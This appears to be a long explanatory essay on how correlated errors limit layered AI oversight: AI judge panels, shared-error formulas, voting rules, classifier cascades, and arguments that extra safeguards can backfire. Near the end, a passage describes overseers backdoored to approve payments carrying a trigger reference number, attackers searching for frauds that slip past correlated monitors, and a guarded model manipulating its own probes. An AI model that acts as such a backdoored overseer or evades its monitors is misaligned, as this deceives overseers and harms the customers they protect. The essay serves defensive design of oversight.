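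The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and on average a program failed about 7 in every 10,000 tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

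Using two universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all the same tests. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs.

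The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, argued with several former students that the experiment had measured casual work by "classroom programmers" and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA study said to contradict them had tested whether failures were independent. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from a development process much like UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

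Knight and Leveson clearly had the better argument on whether designers may assume independence. They never claimed that diversity was useless, and their own figures show that it helped. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while three programs voting together failed about 40 times. That made the system about 17 times more reliable, which is well worth having. But if the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed only about once.

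Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents from five product families, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The circle through the points can be far larger when they lie nearly in a line.

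Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Voting dealt well with mistakes that only one program made, but the worst groups failed 419 times because their members shared the same error. For AI overseers, this suggests that buying models from different suppliers helps but does not ensure that they fail on different cases.

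Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that components fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways components could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than leave diversity to chance.

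### Simple guards beside complex systems

One such change is to put a much simpler device beside the complex one. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends trusting AI components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards, some of which are simple enough for engineers to understand almost completely.

Testing alone cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. For conventional systems, engineers solve this by understanding the design so well that they have strong grounds for confidence before testing starts. They can do the same for a guard with one narrow job, but not for a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and its workings are obscure.

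*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which needs little more than a radar and some well-understood equations for how a car moves. Engineers can make a strong case that it will prevent, say, forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. The brake does not need to recognise what is ahead, so an image that causes an error in the car's vision software need not make the brake fail.

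A guard loses this advantage if it takes its information from the system it is guarding. Some guards for self-driving cars check each planned manoeuvre against the AI's picture of the road. If the vision software fails to detect a pedestrian, neither the planner nor the guard will account for that pedestrian, however carefully engineers have verified the guard.

The main objection to simple guards is that each covers few hazards. Emergency braking for highways does nothing about a cyclist at a city junction. A guard can also trigger wrongly. It may brake for something the car was about to steer around, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. At the bank, a payment cap could block the monthly payroll. After enough false alarms, people tend to look for ways to switch the guard off.

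Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, shows how narrow the coverage can be for AI agents by testing a guard made of 174 fixed text patterns that flag dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. The guard missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two test sets that its developers had used to improve the rules. It missed 53% in a third set, which covered areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud computing. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the patterns, but an attacker who knows them can write an action that matches none.

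The patterns were still valuable because they rarely missed the same actions as the AI judges in the study, while the judges often missed the same actions as one another. But a set of extra rules for cloud computing, which cut the guard's own misses by a fifth, caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had let through. A designer extending a guard should therefore start with the cases the other layers missed.

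Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a middle layer to reduce false alarms. Suppose a self-driving car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. As the car gets close, the emergency brake would detect an obstacle and stop the car hard. A separate safety system, using AI with a simpler model of the road, could detect an unidentified object earlier and have the car change lanes as a precaution. Nobody can fully verify this middle system, but it only has to make emergencies rarer, and the brake remains as a backup if it fails.

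Coverage is harder to fix. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards for different situations, with a selector that switches between them or turns off those that seem inappropriate. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the situation. If it can turn off every guard, it becomes another hidden component with the final say, so a cautious designer would keep at least one basic guard out of its control.

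General-purpose language models are the hardest to guard in this way, because their makers do not know where people will use them and cannot list the hazards in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for such models can enforce only very general standards, and only weakly. An organisation that uses a model for a particular purpose is better placed to list the hazards. For example, a bank knows which payments it should never make, even if the laboratory that trained its payments agent does not.

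## Measuring how often overseers fail together

A bank can test whether its overseers fail on different cases. It gives each overseer the same few hundred payments, all known to be fraudulent, and counts how many get past two overseers at once. These shared errors are the dangerous ones because the money goes out when both overseers approve a fraud, whereas an objection from either would prompt somebody to take a second look.

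### Two overseers and the same false claim

Suppose that one overseer wrongly approves a share p₁ of the fraudulent payments and another a share p₂. For each payment, let E₁ be 1 if the first overseer errs and 0 if it doesn't, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both err, so its average is the rate of shared error. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is P(both err) − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the error correlation ρ (rho). It is zero for independent overseers and positive for overseers that tend to err on the same cases. Solving for the shared error gives

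P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each overseer misses 10% of frauds, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of frauds that both approve is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Independent overseers would both approve 1% of frauds. At a correlation of 0.39, close to what researchers have measured for AI models, they would both approve about 4.5%. The second overseer would then catch only about 55% of the frauds the first one misses, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

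The error rates alone allow a wide range of results:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both err) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The overlap cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate overseer, and it can be zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%. Two overseers that each miss 10% of frauds could share none of their errors or all of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call a shared error "false agreement". In their example, overseers with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent and 5% at worst, a tenfold difference with no change in either overseer's accuracy.

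A designer choosing a second overseer has to consider both its accuracy and its correlation with the first. Suppose the bank replaces the second overseer with a more unusual one, which lowers the correlation from 0.39 to 0.2 but misses 20% of frauds instead of 10%. Both overseers then miss 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 4.4%, of frauds, which is almost no improvement.

The bank should measure all these quantities on fraudulent payments only. An overseer's overall accuracy also counts the honest payments it wrongly blocks, which are a nuisance but a different problem from missed fraud.

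### Nine judges, about two votes

For larger panels, researchers often convert the average correlation into a number of independent votes. If k overseers make errors with the same variance v and an average pairwise correlation φ (phi), the average of their errors has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

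A panel of k overseers counts as k independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, where φ is the average correlation. When φ is 0.39, a panel of any size counts as at most about 2.6 independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI "judges", models that grade or classify text, from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they pick the likelier of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two responses. For the first three datasets, 100 people had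 labelled each item, and their majority label counted as the right answer.

Kohli then simulated judges that had the same error rates on items of similar difficulty but voted independently. The last column of the table gives their accuracy.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote of the panel | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
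| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with 0.02% for independent judges.

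More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Giving more weight to judges with a good record raised it only to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which also accounts for correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Reweighting only changes how much each judge's vote counts, so it cannot recover an answer that no judge gave.

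Kohli also varied the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels and the randomness of the answers, with almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

The choice of items may explain part of the result. A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, and a judge that sides with a large human minority counts as wrong. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

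Larger panels do little better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of language question and again found about two effective votes. In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 judges scored the quality of answers, and their scores had average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. Correlations that high would limit a panel of any size to between 1.4 and 2 effective votes. The problem looks worse in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

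A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. Finding such swaps requires labelled cases, so a bank would need its own collection of known frauds.

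Asking one model many times is a poor substitute for using several overseers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so that figure will not apply to them, but their repeated answers still come from a single model.

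### Why pairs are not enough

The average correlation between pairs of overseers does not determine how often three or more fail together. Suppose three overseers review 1,000 frauds, each misses 100, and each pair has 10 misses in common. Every pairwise correlation is then zero. If all three pairs share the same 10 misses, those 10 frauds get past all three overseers, and the third catches nothing that the other two both miss. If each pair shares a different 10, no fraud gets past all three.

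In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and measures its effect. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The prediction was right for panels of two, but the gap widened as Chen added models. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

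Joint failures were also much more common when models had to write their own answers. Chen gave models 79 science questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right when the options were included, but every model failed on 10 of the questions when they were removed. When dozens of models choose from four options, one will often be right by luck, and the same is probably true of large panels that can only approve or refuse.

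Mistakes in the answer key can inflate all of these figures, because every model that gives the true answer then counts as wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists this as one possible cause of the correlations it found, which were roughly 0.65 between the errors of 15 small models estimating numerical quantities, after adjustments for extreme items. When every overseer gets a case wrong, it makes sense to check the label first, since the label itself may be wrong.

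The bank's safest course is to count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from correlations. It needs a fair number of cases to estimate the rate precisely. If 9 of 200 known frauds get past both overseers, the measured rate is 4.5%, but the true rate could easily be 2% or 8%.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Two papers from 2025 found that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Accuracy also mattered by itself, as pairs of accurate models made similar mistakes even when they differed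 in both company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

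where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. An overseer is therefore likely to be too generous to a model that shares its misconceptions.

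The result does not seem to depend much on the choice of measure. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts only agreement on the same wrong answer, and this measure ranks pairs of models in much the same order.

Later evidence mostly supports this, though less clearly. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. The newer models in the sample were also more often large and closed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of age from that of size. Agreement with human readers rose at a comparable rate. Kohli's results also fit the trend, since keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

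*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) appears to contradict the trend, but its measure of similarity does not correct for chance. It tested 12 models on trick questions about everyday life and, for each pair, divided the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed. The five most similar pairs were all weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. However, two independent models that each fail half the questions would score 0.33, while two that each fail a tenth would score 0.05. Weak models would therefore look more similar than strong ones even if their errors were independent.

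The 2025 finding probably holds for exam-style questions, but the evidence doesn't establish it for the work of overseeing other models. A higher correlation between models' errors also doesn't necessarily mean more shared errors. If two models each err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 8.8% of cases. If better successors each err 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in only 3.1%. The newer pair is safer overall, but its second model catches only 38% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 56% in the older pair.

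### Finding shared errors without an answer key

In daily use, nobody has labels giving the correct answers for the cases that overseers judge. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that works without them. The tester gives each overseer a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both overseers do this, they have made a shared error, which the tester can count without knowing which claim is true.

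The count is only a minimum. Suppose that two overseers see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test reveals 6 errors. In the other 4, at least one overseer has rejected the true claim. When both have rejected it, their answers are consistent, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them from agreement on the truth without further assumptions.

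Gorbett and colleagues tried the test on 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They took each model's verdict both from its written yes or no and from a "probe", a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. After correcting for many models' tendency to answer yes, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The test works worst on overseers trained to give consistent answers, which designers would otherwise prefer. It also requires the two claims in each pair to be real opposites. If a pair is badly written and both claims are true, the test would report errors that do not exist.

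Reading the probes instead of the written answers reduced shared error from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

The same study explains why pairing models from different families reduces shared error so little. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two of the families contributed only one model each, both less accurate, and these appeared only in mixed pairs. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without those models. For the first type of probe, the correlation was then 0.364 within families and 0.295 across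 them, with error rates of about 21% in both groups. Putting these figures into the formula gives shared errors of 10.4% and 9.3%, close to the measured 9.8% and 8.9%. About half of the shared error comes from the p₁p₂ term, which changing families does not affect.

Individual pairs varied far more than this, with shared error ranging from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer can gain much more by measuring particular pairs than by following a rule about families. Kohli's figures support this, since each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Using a different family is still better than using a new prompt for the same model. In *SynthAVE*, where some configurations differed only in their prompts, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

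A bank with access to its models' internal activity can also use the probes to decide which agreed cases a person should review. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less confident probe was to changing its verdict. Of the closest 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random sample.

### Evidence that does not come from another model

If AI judges share so many errors, a natural remedy is to add another kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code being judged. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges assess 3,241 programs written by other models, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The full set of tests determined whether each program was correct.

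The number of effective votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the 16% of programs where the judges had split four to three, and did not change on the rest. Shu found the same pattern with nine judges, where the gain on one-vote splits was 10.4 points, and on a harder set of problems, where it was 23.3 points.

The zeros arise because replacing one vote changes the total by at most one, which can reverse a four-to-three decision but not a five-to-two decision. The effective-vote figure didn't show the benefit because it averages over all cases, and the new evidence can change the outcome in only a few of them. To save resources, a designer can run the tests only on one-vote splits and reach the same decisions.

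Giving the tests one extra vote is a good way to use a panel that the designer has to keep, but it is weak support for having the panel. Running the tests and ignoring the judges gave 87.6% accuracy, and the best single judge reached 87.2%. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 came when the vote was not close, so one extra vote could not correct them. A designer who trusts the tests more than the judges can instead let a failed test block the program.

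Shu's set-up favours the partial tests. A program that passes the full set also passes any part of it, so the partial tests never reject a correct program. Even so, the tests' errors were not independent of the judges' errors. The tests gained 11.2 points on the close votes, while simulated evidence with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors would have gained 14.6. The difference is probably because some programs are difficult for both judges and tests.

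### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

These experiments measure honest error on questions with known answers. Most also use fixed questions, whereas an overseer usually judges another model's work, where Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated. A disloyal overseer is a harder case, since it can do well on every test and then fail deliberately in use. For example, two overseers could be trained to approve any payment with a certain reference number, much like the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. In the bank's tests, they might each miss 10% of frauds, with a correlation of 0.39 between their errors. On payments with that number, both error rates are 100% and the lower bound on shared error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so they always fail together, even if they never communicate or collude.

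An outside attacker can have a similar effect on overseers that are entirely loyal. If 4.5% of varied frauds get past both overseers, an attacker who keeps trying new ones will succeed after about 22 attempts on average, compared with 100 if the overseers were independent. The attacker can then repeat the fraud that worked. The bank can use the measured rate to estimate how long the attacker's search will take, but can learn little from it about how much money it will lose afterwards.

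## Combining verdicts, and the cost of each added layer

Letting any one reviewer block an action lets through far less harm than a majority vote does, but it also blocks more harmless work. Suppose a bank's AI agents attempt a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and three reviewers check every one. Each reviewer misses a share m = 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share f = 2% of harmless ones, independently of the others. The bank could block an action if any one reviewer objects (a veto), if at least two object (a majority), or only if all three object (unanimity).

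| Rule for blocking | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Blocked actions that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | m: 10 | f: about 20,000 | 1 in 220 |
| Veto | m³: 0.1 | 1 − (1 − f)³: about 58,800 | 1 in 590 |
| Majority | 3m²(1 − m) + m³: 2.8 | 3f²(1 − f) + f³: about 1,200 | 1 in 13 |
| Unanimity | 1 − (1 − m)³: 27.1 | f³: about 8 | 9 in 10 |

The majority rule catches more harmful actions than a single reviewer and wrongly blocks fewer harmless ones. The veto catches almost every harmful action, but it wrongly blocks nearly three times as many harmless ones as a single reviewer does. Requiring unanimity to block catches fewer harmful actions than a single reviewer would, because any reviewer can then allow a harmful action, which gives each of them the final say on approval. The wrong blocks number in the tens of thousands because harmless actions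 outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

The best rule depends on what each kind of error costs. Moving from a majority to a veto stops 2.7 more harmful actions but wrongly blocks about 57,600 more harmless ones, or roughly 21,000 for each harm prevented. If a wrong block costs the bank $5 in staff time, the veto saves money only when a harmful action costs more than about $107,000 on average. Moving from unanimity to a majority adds only about 48 wrong blocks per harm prevented, so it saves money when a harmful action costs more than about $240 on average.

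The bank can use a veto for large irreversible payments and a majority for everything else. If only 1,000 of the million actions are such payments, the veto wrongly blocks about 59 of them, which staff can easily sort out.

Correlation changes these figures a good deal. A simple way to model it is to assume that all three reviewers reach the same verdict on a share ρ of actions, as if they were one reviewer, and judge the rest independently. Every pair then has an error correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0.39, the veto misses about 4 harmful actions instead of 0.1, and the majority misses 5.6 instead of 2.8. Wrong blocks under the veto fall to about 43,700 because more of the false alarms overlap, but under the majority rule they rise sevenfold to about 8,500. The veto still misses fewer harmful actions than one reviewer, but by a factor of only 2.5 instead of 100.

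In this model, moving from a majority to a veto adds 21,000 wrong blocks for each extra harm prevented, whatever the correlation. Every rule gives the same result when all three reviewers agree, so correlation reduces the extra harms prevented and the extra wrong blocks in the same proportion. Real reviewers may be more or less correlated on harmful actions than on harmless ones, so a bank should rerun the comparison with its own counts.

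### What deployed classifiers cost

Running three reviewers on every action also triples the cost of reviewing. A cascade is cheaper because a fast overseer checks every action and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate overseer. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second review, not a refusal.

Suppose the first stage misses 1% of harmful actions and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage is one of the bank's ordinary reviewers. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 10.9 harmful actions, barely more than the reviewer alone. But the pair wrongly blocks only about 2,000 harmless actions instead of 20,000, and the reviewer reads only the 100,000 or so flagged actions instead of all million. The drawback is that nobody rechecks the actions the first stage lets through.

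Anthropic has published how much compute and how many refusals several generations of such a system added. The system uses "constitutional classifiers", models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and are trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first prototype that put robustness ahead of convenience and refused far too many requests. An improved version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests.

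Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first was their own version of the previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers.

| System | Added compute (previous generation = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious flaws found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
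| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Production version, with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The production version's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the previous generation as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and slightly higher than those of the two intermediate versions.

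The improvement in security is less certain than the reduction in cost. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the production version, two in 226,000 on the single classifier, and five in 569,000 on the cascade. These counts are too small to rank the three systems with any confidence.

Most of the first big saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model rather than from layering. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, but the new model accounted for a factor of three, leaving a factor of 1.8 for everything else. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second on the same traffic, but it made up 77% of the cascade's cost because it read all the traffic while the second stage read about a tenth. The layer that reads everything is therefore the first place to look for savings.

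In the production version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced that layer with a probe, which reuses calculations the guarded model has already made. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused fewer than 1% of those.

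Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more harmful exchanges than a pair of classifiers that used more compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. But a probe depends on the inner workings of the model it guards. Anthropic argues that these are hard to manipulate, which may be true for outsiders but is less reassuring if the model itself might try to manipulate them.

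### Why safer agents can lose customers

Even a cheap safeguard puts a seller at a disadvantage if competitors do without it. Tomašev and colleagues call this problem adverse selection, a term economists use for markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose that safeguards add 10 cents to the cost of a task and save the customer 30 cents in expected losses. A customer who knew this would pay the extra, but one who cannot tell the safe agent from the unsafe one buys the cheaper one. The seller of the safe agent must then absorb the cost, drop the safeguards or leave the market, and the agents that remain are on average more dangerous.

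Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let a seller charge more. This works only if the certificate reflects actual safety, and they concede that the risks of a complex task can't always be estimated in advance. A certifier that depends on sellers for income would also have a reason to be lenient.

Certificates do little when the harm falls on somebody other than the customer. A company whose agent floods a shared database with unchecked summaries saves money, while everyone else who searches the database gets worse results, so even a well-informed customer may prefer that agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose charges that make an agent's price include the costs it imposes on others, such as a fee for adding redundant data.

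Lowering the safety tax helps in both situations. A safeguard that adds 1% to compute gives a careless competitor much less of an advantage than one that adds 23.7%. Wrong refusals may do more commercial damage than the extra compute in either case, since customers notice every one and hardly ever see the harm a safeguard prevented.

### When another layer makes things worse

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known argument against piling up safeguards. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both "interactive complexity", where parts interact in ways nobody planned for, and "tight coupling", where trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can work out what is happening. It also argues that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds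 of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

An AI system could fail in the same way. A fraud monitor might pause an agent halfway through moving money between two accounts. A balance checker then finds money missing and freezes both accounts, and a recovery program restarts the transfer from the beginning. Each safeguard worked as designed, but together they locked out a customer and may have sent the money twice.

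Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this. Their example is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. But they think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller's mistake need not cause a collision.

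For the bank, this might mean giving an agent its own account with a small balance instead of adding a fourth reviewer. Perrow's argument also seems to apply more to layers that pause, restart or reverse work, because these can set off events elsewhere. A layer that refuses an action before it starts usually leaves things as they were.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a related argument about people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He wrote it when American officials were hurrying to add guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

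One is that an extra component can bring down the whole system. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine catch fire. Suppose, with unrealistically bad engines, that each stops on one flight in 100 and catches fire on one in 10,000, and that any fire destroys the plane. The risk of disaster with n engines is then roughly

0.01ⁿ + n × 0.0001,

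which is 1.01% for one engine, 0.03% for two, slightly more for three and 0.04% for four. The guards' equivalent of a fire is an insider who helps the attackers, and for an AI overseer it might be an intruder who takes over its access to customer records. Redundancy can also hide faults, because a system with a working spare gives little sign that the main part has failed.

People also rely on one another. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the cause. An AI overseer with no information about the other overseers cannot rely on them in this way, which is a good reason to withhold that information.

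Sagan's remaining reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. A team with a good monitor, for example, may give its agents wider permissions. Norman adds that dedicated workers will bypass a safeguard that stops them doing their jobs, such as by propping open a locked door. A veto that wrongly blocks 58,800 actions would encourage people to bypass it too.

Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that how much these effects matter is an empirical question. To illustrate the danger of shirking, Sagan had started with one guard who is 75% effective and assumed that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance of stopping it is as follows.

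| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column gives a strong reason not to add a third guard, while the last gives a reason to add several more. No public data showed which was closer to the truth, so Bunn recommended mock attacks on real sites to find out. He also noted that a larger force can do things a small one cannot, such as never leaving one person alone with a critical task. A single traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not in a force of twenty.

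*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's ideas and found support for two of them. Insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Bolder operation did not make extra guards counterproductive by itself, though it left the system more exposed to insiders. The result depends on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows. A bank that adds AI overseers without adding anyone to test them and control their permissions would meet that assumption.

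Some critics argue that a budget spread over many layers may buy several weak ones, and that an opponent skilled enough to beat one weak layer may beat them all. The money might then be better spent on a single strong layer. This argument is more persuasive when the threat is a capable attacker than when it is honest error.

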